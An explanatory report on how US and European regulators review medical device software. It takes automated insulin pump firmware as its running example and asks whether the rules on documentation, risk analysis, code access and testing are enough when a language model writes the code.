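# How regulators judge medical device software: clinical outcomes, risk records and the question of machine-generated firmware

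## How the United States authorises a medical device that contains software

An automated insulin pump is a medical device in which a computer program sets much of the insulin dose. The American company Insulet makes a recent example, the Omnipod 6. A small pod sticks to the wearer's body and delivers insulin under the skin. A separate glucose sensor, made by another company, sends readings to the pod by radio. Every five minutes the pod's firmware, the program inside it that controls its hardware, predicts the wearer's glucose over the next hour and raises, lowers or pauses the insulin. An error in the firmware can injure the wearer directly, because too much insulin can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

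In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device that contains software. The FDA (2026) cleared Insulet's Omnipod 6 dosing program on 29 June, eight weeks after receiving the application. With the clearance letter, the agency published Insulet's summary of its evidence. The summary describes a trial in 132 people, compares the device feature by feature with the Omnipod 5, and briefly states that Insulet tested the software and managed its risks according to recognised standards. Nothing in the summary indicates that anyone at the agency read the program. Whether this evidence is enough, and whether it would still be enough if a machine had written the program, depends first on what US law requires.

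### Which products count as devices

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body, and if it does not work mainly by chemical action as a drug does. Intended use therefore matters more than how the product is built. A program that turns glucose readings into insulin doses is a device, while an app that counts steps for general fitness is not. In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists them: software for hospital administration, general wellness, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying certain data, and some programs whose advice clinicians can independently check.

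The FDA first proposed to treat software as a device in a 1987 draft policy. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, considers this a mistake because Congress had written the 1976 device law for physical objects. Kim quotes Vincent Brannigan, a professor who complained to a congressional committee in 1986 that officials saw software as "some kind of new bedpan". The objection is strongest against standalone software. Brannigan accepted that software contained in a medical device was clearly a device, and pump firmware is a clear example.

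The FDA separates software in a medical device, which is part of a piece of hardware, from software as a medical device, which serves a medical purpose without being part of any hardware device. A program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans on an ordinary hospital computer is software as a medical device. The legal division need not match the physical one. The Omnipod's pod, for example, holds both the pump's own software, which must carry out delivery commands and detect faults such as a blocked tube, and the dosing program, which the FDA treats as a "software-only" device with its own authorisation. The FDA cleared the previous model's pump separately, as a device able to "receive, execute, and confirm commands" from dosing software. The split lets a manufacturer combine pumps, sensors and dosing programs from different companies. Both programs are firmware in the ordinary sense,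 and it makes no difference to the wearer which one contains an error.

### Risk classes and routes to market

The 1976 law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers low-risk products such as bandages, class II covers moderate-risk products, and class III covers high-risk products such as pacemakers. Makers in every class must meet general controls, which include registering with the FDA, reporting adverse events and running a quality management system. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are requirements that the FDA writes for a particular type of device. Most class I devices need no review before sale. A device in class II or III usually reaches the market by one of three routes.

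Class III devices go through premarket approval (PMA). The maker must show "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness" with evidence about the device itself, which normally takes clinical trials. Under federal regulations, there is reasonable assurance of safety when valid scientific evidence shows that the probable benefits of the intended use outweigh the probable risks, given proper directions and warnings. There is reasonable assurance of effectiveness when such evidence shows that the device will give clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is for. A device can therefore be approved with known residual risks, and the maker does not have to show that its software is free of defects. Medtronic took this route in 2016 with the MiniMed 670G, the first pump on the US market to adjust background insulin automatically in both directions.

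Any type of device that was not on the market before 28 May 1976 falls into class III automatically, whatever its risk, until the FDA acts. Through De Novo classification, the maker of a new device of low or moderate risk can ask the agency to place it in class I or II instead. The FDA must then find that general controls, with special controls where necessary, give the same reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Clinical data often support such a request, but the law does not always require a trial. Tandem Diabetes Care, another American pump maker, used De Novo for both parts of an automated system in 2019, first for its t:slim X2 pump and then for its dosing program, Control-IQ.

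Those two decisions set what later makers must show. For pumps, the special controls in the FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) centre on physical tests. The maker must measure delivery accuracy across the whole range of rates and volumes, under changing temperature and pressure, on a statistically valid number of pumps. It must also show that the pump detects hazards such as blockages in time, and that intended users can operate it safely. For dosing programs, the FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) lists measures to control each risk. To reduce the risk of harm from wrong doses, the agency requires clinical data, software validation tests, a training plan for users and labelling on compatible drugs. To address the "risk of latent flaws in software", it requires further validation of the software, its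 communication with connected devices, and the features that control risks. The listed measures do not include inspection of the source code.

Once a device has been authorised through De Novo, competitors can use it as a point of comparison in the most common route, 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Act. The maker must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. They must also have the same technological characteristics, or the differences must raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker must supply data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. A 510(k) normally involves no clinical trial. The FDA "approves" a PMA, "grants" a De Novo request and "clears" a 510(k), although press reports tend to call all three approval.

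Insulet has used the 510(k) route for all its dosing programs, but with very different evidence. The earliest, SmartAdjust, had Control-IQ as its predicate. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a main study in which 240 people aged 6 to 70 used the system for 13 weeks. The study had no separate control group, so the investigators compared the results with the same people's earlier treatment. In December 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared a revised version called the Omnipod 5 algorithm. Its main change was to lower the minimum glucose target from 110 to 100 mg/dL. The summary for that revision, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, lists software records and a trial on simulated patients, but no new trial in people. The Omnipod 6 followed six months later, with the Omnipod 5 algorithm as its predicate. In its trial, 132 participants used each system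 for four weeks, and the new system had to be no worse than the old one, within a set margin, on measures such as time spent with dangerously low glucose.

Kim's description of 510(k) as a route designed to eliminate requirements for safety and efficacy testing is too strong for insulin dosing, where the special controls require clinical data. But the equivalence table for the Omnipod 6 covers intended use, compatible insulins, wireless link, operating modes, alarms, glucose targets and the way the pod receives updates, and not source code. Insulet could have rewritten all of the code, by hand or by machine, without changing the table, as long as those features stayed the same. The rewrite would appear in the development and test records, if it appeared anywhere.

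### Europe's notified bodies

The European Union has no central agency that authorises devices as the FDA does. Under its Medical Device Regulation, in force for new products since May 2021, the manufacturer of anything above the lowest risk class hires and pays a notified body, usually a private company such as TÜV SÜD in Germany, which a national authority has designated. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system, examines the technical file, and issues the certificate the manufacturer needs to apply the CE mark and sell across the Union. The Regulation has four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III) and requires a clinical evaluation of every device, although for many devices a manufacturer can use existing data instead of running a new trial. It also puts closed-loop treatment systems in class III, so an automated insulin system that counts as moderate risk in the United States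 appears to belong in Europe's highest class. As in the United States, the reviewer works from the manufacturer's descriptions, risk analyses and test results.

### AI inside the device and AI that wrote its code

Artificial intelligence can run in a medical device, write the device's code, or do both. An AI-enabled device runs an AI model while someone uses it, for example to mark a suspected bleed on a scan. People or machines may have written the ordinary code around that model. A programmer might also ask a large language model to write the code that drives a pump's motor, though the finished pump contains no AI. The pump's code is then model-written code, which is one kind of machine-generated code. Another kind is the output of fixed code generators, which engineers have used for decades to translate control diagrams into code by set rules.

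Most current policy concerns AI-enabled devices. The FDA's working definition depends on whether a device includes an AI-enabled function, not on who or what wrote the rest of the software. In 2025 the agency finished guidance on plans that let makers of AI-enabled devices ship certain changes, agreed in advance, without a new submission. In August 2026 it asked for comments on devices that contain generative AI. Its discussion paper suggests a "competency assessment" that borrows from the way physicians train and qualify, with a set of benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. This makes some sense for a chatbot that advises patients, because its answers vary and may be wrong in ways nobody listed beforehand. It suits a pump with model-written firmware poorly, because the model is no longer involved, the code stays fixed until the next update, and the worry is an ordinary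 programming error that appears only in some rare combination of events.

The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices. According to IntuitionLabs, a vendor of AI services, the update of 4 September 2026 brought it to 1,614 entries, with decisions up to 29 June. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that 1,553 of them (96%) came through 510(k), the route that normally needs no trial, while 40 came through De Novo and 21 through PMA. Radiology accounts for 1,230. Mesko found no device on the list that uses generative AI, though the Congressional Research Service notes that in March 2026 the FDA gave one patient-facing application, from the company RecovryAI, a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale. The FDA says the list is incomplete, because it finds entries by looking for AI-related terms in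 public summaries. Having firmware written by a language model would not in itself put a pump on the list, and the FDA publishes no corresponding list of devices with machine-generated code.

### Outcomes, records and code

The FDA generally does not audit a device's source code, and it measures effects on patients for far fewer devices than is often claimed. Its *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) lists the documentation it wants, such as requirements, risk analyses and test reports, but not source code. Reviewers can ask for more, and government engineers have examined code after serious failures, but those are exceptions. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of those devices to a registered prospective trial. That figure covers only AI-enabled devices and misses unregistered studies,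 so it cannot stand for all device software. It is consistent with a system in which most products need only match a predecessor and the agency relies mainly on bench tests, software tests and development records.

Clearance does not confirm that those records are adequate either. In the Omnipod 6 letter, the FDA reminds Insulet that a finding of substantial equivalence does not mean the agency has determined that the device complies with the Act's other requirements, including the rules on quality management. Those rules require the company to review, approve and document every design change, including changes too small to need a new submission. The FDA may therefore learn of many changes to a pump's firmware after its first clearance only if an inspector asks to see the file.

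## What manufacturers must show about how software was made

An inspector would ask to see the design history file, which holds the plans, requirements, reviews, test results and approvals that a manufacturer builds up while developing a device. When the manufacturer applies to sell the device, it sends the FDA a selection from this file and keeps the rest on its premises. Binding quality rules govern what the company must do and record, and FDA guidance describes what it should submit.

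### The quality rule behind the file

Since 1997, the FDA has required companies to keep records of how they design devices. It had studied recalls from the 1980s and traced about 44% of the quality problems behind them to design faults, which more careful manufacturing would not have caught. The resulting rules, known as design controls, required manufacturers to plan the design, write down what the device must do, check the design against those requirements, confirm that the finished device met its users' needs, and control every later change. A named person had to approve the requirements with a dated signature. The rules explicitly included "software validation and risk analysis, where appropriate".

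The agency replaced most of that text on 2 February 2026. According to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026), the rule now incorporates ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management at device companies, and inspectors follow a new inspection programme. The term "design controls" no longer appears in the regulation, although engineers still use it. Clause 7.3 of ISO 13485 contains the same steps, and the FDA considers the old and new requirements, taken as a whole, substantially similar.

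Under both versions, a manufacturer can choose its programming language, tools and working method, as long as it can show that it followed a controlled process. Whether such a process makes a program dependable is disputed.

### Basic and Enhanced documentation

The FDA's 2023 guidance on software submissions covers every route to market and explicitly includes firmware. It is not binding, and manufacturers may offer different evidence that satisfies the law. It sets out two levels of documentation, Basic and Enhanced.

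A submission needs Enhanced documentation if a failure or flaw in the software could put the patient, the user or anyone nearby at "probable" risk of death or serious injury. Any risk that is not purely hypothetical counts as probable. A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs medical treatment to prevent permanent damage. The manufacturer must assess the risk without counting any safeguards, and must allow for foreseeable misuse and poor cybersecurity. All other software needs Basic documentation.

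The FDA illustrates the test with 27 examples. A hospital infusion pump needs Enhanced documentation because a software fault could make it deliver the wrong flow rate. A continuous glucose monitor also needs Enhanced documentation, while a forehead thermometer and an electric breast pump need only Basic. The agency generally expects Enhanced documentation for class III devices, but a manufacturer can argue otherwise. In one example, an implanted sensor that measures pressure in the artery to the lungs is class III but needs only Basic documentation, because the danger comes from the implant and the operation, not from the software in the external reader.

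By the same reasoning, an automated insulin pump needs Enhanced documentation. It makes no difference who or what wrote its program.

### What goes into the submission

The guidance lists ten items. Seven are the same at both documentation levels, starting with a short statement of which level applies and why.

The software description explains what the program does, who uses it, its inputs and outputs, and whether it contains off-the-shelf components. If the device runs a machine-learning model, the manufacturer should also describe the training data and any steps taken against bias. The description does not have to cover whether an AI model wrote the surrounding code.

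The software requirements specification lists the program's required functions, timing, alarms and error handling, and the range of values it will accept. The specification for an insulin pump might require it to stop delivery and sound an alarm within a set time after detecting a blocked tube. Each requirement needs an identifier so that a reader can trace it to the design and the tests. The architecture diagram shows the program's modules, the data that pass between them, and their links to other products such as a phone or a glucose sensor.

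The risk management file, which covers hazards and safeguards, is the most important of the shared items and needs a fuller explanation below.

The version history lists the software versions that the company tested, with dates and a brief account of what changed. In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2023), a transcript of a webinar for manufacturers, staff said they wanted to know which version the company had used in each bench test, usability test or clinical trial, and didn't need a record of every edit. Reviewers often find that a test is two years old and have to ask what the software looked like at the time. The last entry must describe any difference between the version tested and the version for sale. Such differences matter a good deal for an insulin pump, because a trial is evidence about the version that the participants wore.

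The last shared item is a list of unresolved anomalies, which are known defects the manufacturer has decided not to fix before release. For each one, the manufacturer describes the defect, how it was found, its root cause where possible, its effect on safety, and why it can be left unfixed. A device can therefore reach the market with defects that the FDA knows about.

The levels differ in three items.

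| Item | Basic | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Software design specification | Stays in the manufacturer's own file | Goes into the submission |
| Development and maintenance practices | Summary of the development process, coding standards, methods, tools, change control and maintenance | The same summary, with the full plans for configuration management and maintenance |
| Testing | Summary of all testing, with the full procedure and report for tests of the whole program | The same, with full procedures and reports for tests of single units of code and of units working together |

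The design specification describes how the program meets its requirements. The FDA expects the company to write it before the code, in enough detail that programmers have few decisions left to improvise. It also warns that records created long after the work could raise doubts about whether the company controlled its design process. This warning matters more now that a language model can produce a tidy specification from finished code in minutes, because a reviewer who sees only the document would find it hard to tell whether it was written before the code.

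These documents have to connect, so that reviewers should be able to start from a hazard, find the requirement that addresses it, and then find the test showing that the safeguard works. Until 2023 the FDA asked for a separate table of these links. It now judges the links from the other documents, mainly the risk file, and expects the company to keep the full record itself.

The guidance mentions source code only as something for the manufacturer to check. Code inspections and walkthroughs are among the activities it counts as verification.

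### Risk analysis and the probability of a software fault

The risk file follows ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. The standard defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. An annex to the standard splits the probability into two parts:

P(harm) = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that the situation then leads to harm. The manufacturer estimates both, combines them with the severity of the harm, and compares the result with limits it has set in advance. ISO 14971 does not set an acceptable level of risk.

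In a hypothetical insulin pump fault, the wearer orders a mealtime dose from a phone. The pump delivers it, but the radio message confirming delivery is lost, so the phone sends the order again. A programming error makes the pump treat the repeat as a new order and deliver a second dose. The hazardous situation is the double dose, and the harm is dangerously low glucose.

Doctors could estimate P2 reasonably well from experience with accidental overdoses. P1 is much harder to estimate. For a mechanical part such as a valve, engineers can test a few hundred samples until some fail and calculate a failure rate. Software does not wear out. The error is in every copy of the program from the first day, and the pump will deliver the dose twice whenever the right conditions occur. P1 therefore depends on how often they occur, for example how often a message is lost in the same fraction of a second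 that the pump is saving its records. An engineer who understood the conditions well enough to estimate their frequency would normally fix the error instead.

Plausible guesses vary so widely that the formula is nearly useless. If 100,000 people each take four such doses a day, they take 146 million a year. An error that doubles one dose in a million would double 146 doses a year and seriously harm about seven people. An error that doubles one in 10,000 would double 14,600 and seriously harm about 730. The development records would not show which rate was right.

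The FDA warns that unrealistically low estimates of the probability of software failure lead to unsuitable safeguards. It suggests that in some cases the manufacturer should set that probability to 1, which means assuming the failure will happen, and concentrate on what the software could do wrong. An FDA official at the 2023 webinar called probability "difficult to assess" for software.

Once the company assumes that the double dose will happen, it must guard against it. The FDA prefers a change to the design, such as giving every order its own number so that the pump ignores a repeat. Its second choice is a protective measure, such as an independent limiter that stops delivery when the hourly total gets too high. A warning in the manual is the weakest safeguard. The company must then show that the safeguard is in place and works, and check that it does not create a new hazard. A limiter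 could, for example, withhold insulin that the wearer needs.

Assuming that software will fail is a sensible way to treat identified hazards, and it works as well for model-written code as for any other. But it cannot help with a hazard that nobody has identified. Taken literally, it would also mean that no software safeguard could ever reduce a risk, because the safeguard would be assumed to fail too. Manufacturers therefore have to rely on tests, or on hardware and separate programs that are unlikely to fail at the same time as the main software.

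### IEC 62304 and its safety classes

ISO 14971 covers the whole device. IEC 62304 covers the software, from planning to maintenance after sale. The edition that the FDA's guidance refers to dates from 2006, with an amendment from the following decade. The standard sorts software into three safety classes:

- Class A: the software cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or any such situation carries an acceptable risk once safeguards outside the software are taken into account.
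- Class B: the risk remains unacceptable after those safeguards, but the possible harm is not serious.
- Class C: the risk remains unacceptable after those safeguards, and the possible harm is death or serious injury.

Under IEC 62304, a manufacturer of class A software must plan the work, write requirements, test the whole program, and manage releases, changes and reported problems. For class B it must also document the architecture and check the individual units of code and how they fit together. Class C adds a detailed design for every unit and stricter checks, such as those for memory overflow, fault handling and behaviour at the limits of permitted values. When assessing the consequences of a software failure, the manufacturer must set the probability of the failure at 1.

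The IEC 62304 classes do not correspond exactly to the FDA's two levels. The FDA assesses the danger before any safeguards, whereas IEC 62304 takes account of safeguards outside the software. An insulin pump with a reliable hardware limiter might drop from class C to a lower class, and its manufacturer could then leave out the detailed design. The same pump would still need Enhanced documentation in the United States, including the design specification. At the webinar, an FDA official said that, for development practices, classes A and B largely match Basic and class C matches Enhanced. He advised companies to apply the FDA's own test for everything else.

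A manufacturer can also use IEC 62304 to shorten its submission, by declaring that it conforms to certain clauses of the standard instead of summarising its development practices. For Enhanced documentation, these include the whole clause on planning, which for class C software covers the choice of standards, methods and tools. But the company declares only that it made such a plan, and it need not send the plan to the FDA. A company that chooses the declaration can skip the summary, which is the one place in the guidance where a manufacturer would naturally mention that a language model wrote some of the firmware.

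### Code whose history is unknown

Few devices contain only code that the manufacturer wrote. A pump may use a commercial operating system, a radio library from the chip supplier and some open-source code. IEC 62304 calls such code software of unknown provenance, or SOUP. The term covers generally available software not developed for the device, and older software that lacks adequate development records.

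The standard permits SOUP even in class C software. The manufacturer must identify each item by name, maker and version, and decide how to handle updates. For classes B and C, it must also state what it needs the item to do and what hardware and software the item depends on. If failure of the item could contribute to a hazardous situation, the manufacturer must read the supplier's published list of known bugs and consider whether any of them could cause harm. The FDA uses the similar term off-the-shelf software for components over which the manufacturer "cannot claim complete software life cycle control". In separate guidance, the FDA also expects manufacturers of high-risk devices to provide some assurance that the supplier's development methods were sound, if possible from an audit.

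It is more natural to treat model-written code as the manufacturer's own, like any other code it commissions, than as software of unknown provenance (SOUP). The code therefore needs the full set of requirements, design, review and tests. Although no one can fully reconstruct how the model arrived at the code, it fits the definition of SOUP badly because the model wrote it for this device, and it was neither generally available nor previously developed. The SOUP requirements would not help much either, because new code has no other users and no published list of bugs. If the model adds an open-source library, that library is SOUP, and the manufacturer has to notice that it is there.

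### Development tools and AI coding assistants

Programmers build software with other software, such as compilers, which translate source code into instructions for the chip, and tools that run tests or track changes. In 2002 the FDA stated in the Federal Register that the duty to validate software under the quality regulation extended to tools used to develop software. *General Principles of Software Validation*, the agency's main guidance of that year, also applied the duty to tools that manufacturers use to design, build and test device software.

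The position is now less clear, because the agency has replaced both the provision and that part of the guidance. The duty now comes from ISO 13485. Clause 4.1.6 requires a company to validate software it uses in its quality management system, both before first use and after changes, with effort in proportion to the risk. Clauses 7.5.6 and 7.6 set similar duties for software used in production and in measurement. The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) explains these clauses. It covers AI tools used in production or quality management. It does not cover the verification or validation of the device's own software, and none of the four long examples in its appendix is a tool that writes device code.

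In one FDA example, a programmer uses a debugger, a tool for stepping through code to find errors, while writing a program that tracks a company's corrective actions. The FDA does not require the company to validate the debugger, because it is not part of the finished system. A manufacturer would have a weak case for treating an AI coding assistant the same way. The assistant doesn't ship with the product either, but the code it writes does. A cautious company would validate the assistant for the particular job it does.

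Under the FDA's guidance, the effort needed to validate a software tool depends on whether its failure could foreseeably lead to a quality problem that compromises safety. In one of the FDA's examples, a system automatically reorders materials for a factory, and a qualified person checks them before use. The risk is moderate because that person should catch a mistake. In the next example, the system also does the checking, and the risk is high. By analogy, an assistant that drafts code for an engineer to review and test would need modest validation, while an agent that writes, reviews and accepts its own code would need much more. The FDA expects a record of the intended use, the risk analysis, the tests, any problems found, the conclusion, and who did the work and when. A company may rely partly on the supplier's own evidence, and the FDA accepts that auditing a software supplier is not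 always possible.

Validating a language model is difficult partly because it may not give the same answer twice. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent the same 70 requests to 14 commercial deployments of language models, five times on each of two days. The models had to judge whether public FDA documents for blood glucose meters met particular requirements. Every deployment gave differing output for at least one request, and 12 changed at least one verdict, for example from "satisfied" to "not satisfied". One model gave the same verdicts all day, then changed one or two of them the next day under the same model name. Suzuki works for a company that has built a pipeline designed to avoid this problem, and the study did not test coding. But it shows that a company cannot validate a hosted model once and assume it will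 keep behaving the same way.

A model may give different answers to the same request, which matters less for firmware than for document checking. A document assessment is used directly, so a different answer tomorrow is a problem. When a model writes code, the company stores, tests and ships that exact version, and never needs the model to produce the same code again. IEC 62304 requires manufacturers of class B or C software to control tools and settings that could affect the program, such as the compiler version. A sensible manufacturer would also record the model, the date and the instructions, but most of the assurance has to come from checking the code.

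A serious risk with machine-generated firmware is that the checks on it are not independent. A company could ask the same model to write the requirements, the code and the tests. If the model misunderstood how a pump should handle a repeated order, all three would contain the same mistake. Every requirement would have its test, every test would pass, and the file would look complete. Neither IEC 62304 nor the FDA's 2023 guidance forbids this.

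### Cybersecurity and the list of components

In December 2022, Congress added cybersecurity duties to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in section 524B. They apply to any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet, and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets the connection requirement broadly, so a pump that communicates with a phone by Bluetooth would normally meet it. The manufacturer must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and supply updates that correct known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular schedule and critical ones as soon as possible.

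The manufacturer must also supply a software bill of materials, a list of the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the device. When researchers find a flaw in a common library, manufacturers and hospitals can use the list to see which devices contain it. The list is much less useful for finding out how the software was written. A code-generating model may reproduce a flawed routine from an open-source project without importing the project, and the routine would then be in the device but not on the list.

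At the 2023 webinar, an FDA official said that for cybersecurity the agency considers how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness and what the effect would be, not how likely an attack is. The manufacturer of a cyber device must supply this analysis as well as the ordinary safety risk assessment.

### When a changed program needs a new submission

Manufacturers update firmware often, and the FDA does not review every update. For a device cleared through 510(k), federal regulations require a new submission when a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change to the intended use. The manufacturer decides whether a change meets either condition. Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, a change made only to strengthen cybersecurity, or only to return the device to its cleared specification, normally needs just a note in the company's file. A new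 submission is likely to be needed if the change creates a new risk of significant harm, adds or alters a safeguard against such harm, or significantly affects clinical performance.

Whether the company should submit its correction to the pump that delivers double doses depends on the cleared specification, even though the changed lines of code could be the same either way. If the specification already required the pump to ignore repeated orders, the correction restores the specification, and the company can simply document it. If nobody had thought of repeated orders, the correction adds a new safeguard against serious harm, and the company should submit it.

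Suppose a company has a language model rewrite an entire program without changing its behaviour. The FDA's 2017 guidance applies the same questions to this kind of restructuring, called refactoring, as to other software changes. A company confident that risk and performance had not changed could answer no to all of them and ship the new program without telling the FDA. The agency might learn of the rewrite later, because the next submission for that device should highlight software changes that affect safety and effectiveness. The rule is stricter for devices with premarket approval, where the manufacturer needs approval for changes that affect safety or effectiveness and reports many lesser changes each year.

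A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer get certain changes authorised in advance. Congress created the legal basis for these plans in December 2022, in section 515C of the Act. The section covers devices in general, although the FDA's best-known guidance on PCCPs concerns AI-enabled devices. In its submission, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will develop and test them, what results they must achieve, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make and release those changes, as long as it tests them as the plan describes and records the results. A change that fails its tests or falls outside the plan is subject to the ordinary rules. The FDA can also require particular labelling, or a notice if the device does not work as intended after a change.

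A company could in principle include a change like Insulet's lower glucose target in a PCCP, along with the tests the change would have to pass. To prevent a chain of unreviewed changes, the law lets later applicants use only the version that the FDA originally authorised as a predicate, even if the device has since been altered under the plan.

A PCCP is of little use for machine-generated code because it covers changes that would otherwise need a submission, and a rewrite that leaves the pump's behaviour unchanged may not need one.

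### Who may demand the source code

One of the two ways the FDA can obtain source code is through its review of a new device. Reviewers may ask for any information they need to judge safety and effectiveness, and a manufacturer that refuses may not get clearance. But when a manufacturer at the 2023 webinar worried about having to trace tests to source code, the FDA official replied, "we're not asking you to provide source code as part of a review". He added that reviewers who notice problems in the documents can ask for more.

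The other way is inspection under Section 704 of the Act, which lets FDA inspectors examine records, files and processes at factories that make prescription devices, with exceptions for matters such as pricing and most personnel data. Manufacturers must also let the agency see and copy the records that device law requires them to keep, and since 2022 the FDA has been able to demand device records without a visit. If a company refuses an inspection, the FDA can treat its products as adulterated, which makes them illegal to sell. None of these provisions mentions source code by name, but it is a product of the design process and part of the controlled design records. Inspectors therefore have a strong claim to it, though the FDA does not use its full power to see code. The 2026 quality rule widened access by ending an exception that let companies withhold internal audit reports.

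In Europe, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art. It also gives notified bodies access to the technical documentation, including software test records. A notified body can demand further tests or evidence before it issues a certificate, and national authorities can demand documents after a device is on sale. The Regulation has no specific rule on source code.

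The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by a notified body. National market surveillance authorities may then demand the source code, but only if they give reasons, need the code to check compliance, and have exhausted other tests and documents or found them insufficient. Notified bodies may examine the trained model and its parameters under similar conditions. These powers are not yet in use for devices. The high-risk requirements were due to apply to devices from August 2027, but Suzuki now gives 2028 as the starting date for those that need a notified body. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of those requirements would no longer apply to them directly.

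The Act covers AI systems, which it defines by their ability to infer from the input they receive how to produce an output. A pump program with fixed rules does not do this, even if a language model wrote the rules, so the Act does not cover it. A recital excludes systems whose rules were "defined solely by natural persons", and a lawyer could argue that model-written rules fall outside this exclusion, but the program would still have to meet the main definition. The coding assistant is itself an AI system, but writing software is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. European authorities will therefore have an express right to the source code of a program that uses a trained model to read scans, even though most of its behaviour comes from the model's parameters. They will have no such right for an insulin pump with fixed rules, whose behaviour comes entirely from its code.

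## What testing can and cannot prove about rare failures

If nobody outside the company reads a pump's code, most of the assurance has to come from running the pump and seeing whether it fails. This works well for common failures. For rare failures, simple arithmetic limits how much a test record without failures can prove, and the limit is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the code.

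### The rule of three

Suppose a device goes through n independent trials and has the same unknown probability p of failing in each. The probability that it gets through all of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A clean record does not mean that p is zero, because an unreliable device sometimes gets lucky. Statisticians usually rule out only those values of p that would have made a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

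(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

According to the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The rule also holds for continuous use, with n as the total time on test.

If 300 people wear a new insulin pump for six months and its software never causes a dangerous dose, the trial has covered 150 patient-years without a failure. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then 3/150, or 0.02 per patient-year. If 100,000 people go on to use the pump, that result is consistent with anything from zero to 2,000 failures a year. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000 patient-years, the company would need 30,000 patient-years without a failure, for example 60,000 people for six months. A single failure would raise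 the requirement to about 47,000 patient-years. Real trials can be much smaller than this example. The Omnipod 6 trial covered about ten patient-years on the new system.

The trial of 300 people could still catch some serious errors. The hypothetical pump delivers a mealtime dose twice when a confirmation message gets lost. At four doses a day, the participants would take about 219,000 doses. If the error doubled one dose in 10,000, the trial would contain about 22 double doses. If it doubled one in a million, there would be an 80% chance that the trial contained none, in which case the pump would go on sale with the error. Somebody also has to recognise a double dose when it happens. A wearer whose glucose drops after lunch may think they misjudged the carbohydrates in the meal.

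### Rates that testing cannot reach

Engineers met this problem in aviation, where the usual requirement for critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement is not extravagant.

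Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA, worked out how long it would take to demonstrate such a rate. A program's faults are fixed, but its inputs come from an unpredictable world, so its failures look random from outside. If every input has the same probability p of causing a failure, and K inputs arrive each hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

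1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

For a system to have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure must be about ten billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the falling failure rate does not avoid the need for impractically long tests. Butler and Finelli applied this method to an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as six bugs were fixed. According to their fitted curve, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 bugs were fixed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control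 system, because the bugs that cause frequent failures are found first. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Redundancy is another way to guard against rare failures. Separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version failed independently on one input in a million, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program each ran on a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Similarly, a language model that writes both a program and its tests may make the same mistake in both. To confirm that two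 versions fail independently, a company would have to measure how often they fail together, which again takes an enormous amount of testing.

This weakens one of the safeguards that pump makers rely on, a separate program that limits the hourly dose. Ordinary testing cannot confirm that the limiter and the main program will fail together only very rarely. The best reasons to believe they will come from the design, for example if the limiter is hardware, or has a much simpler job and shares nothing with the main program.

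### Conditions for relying on a clean record

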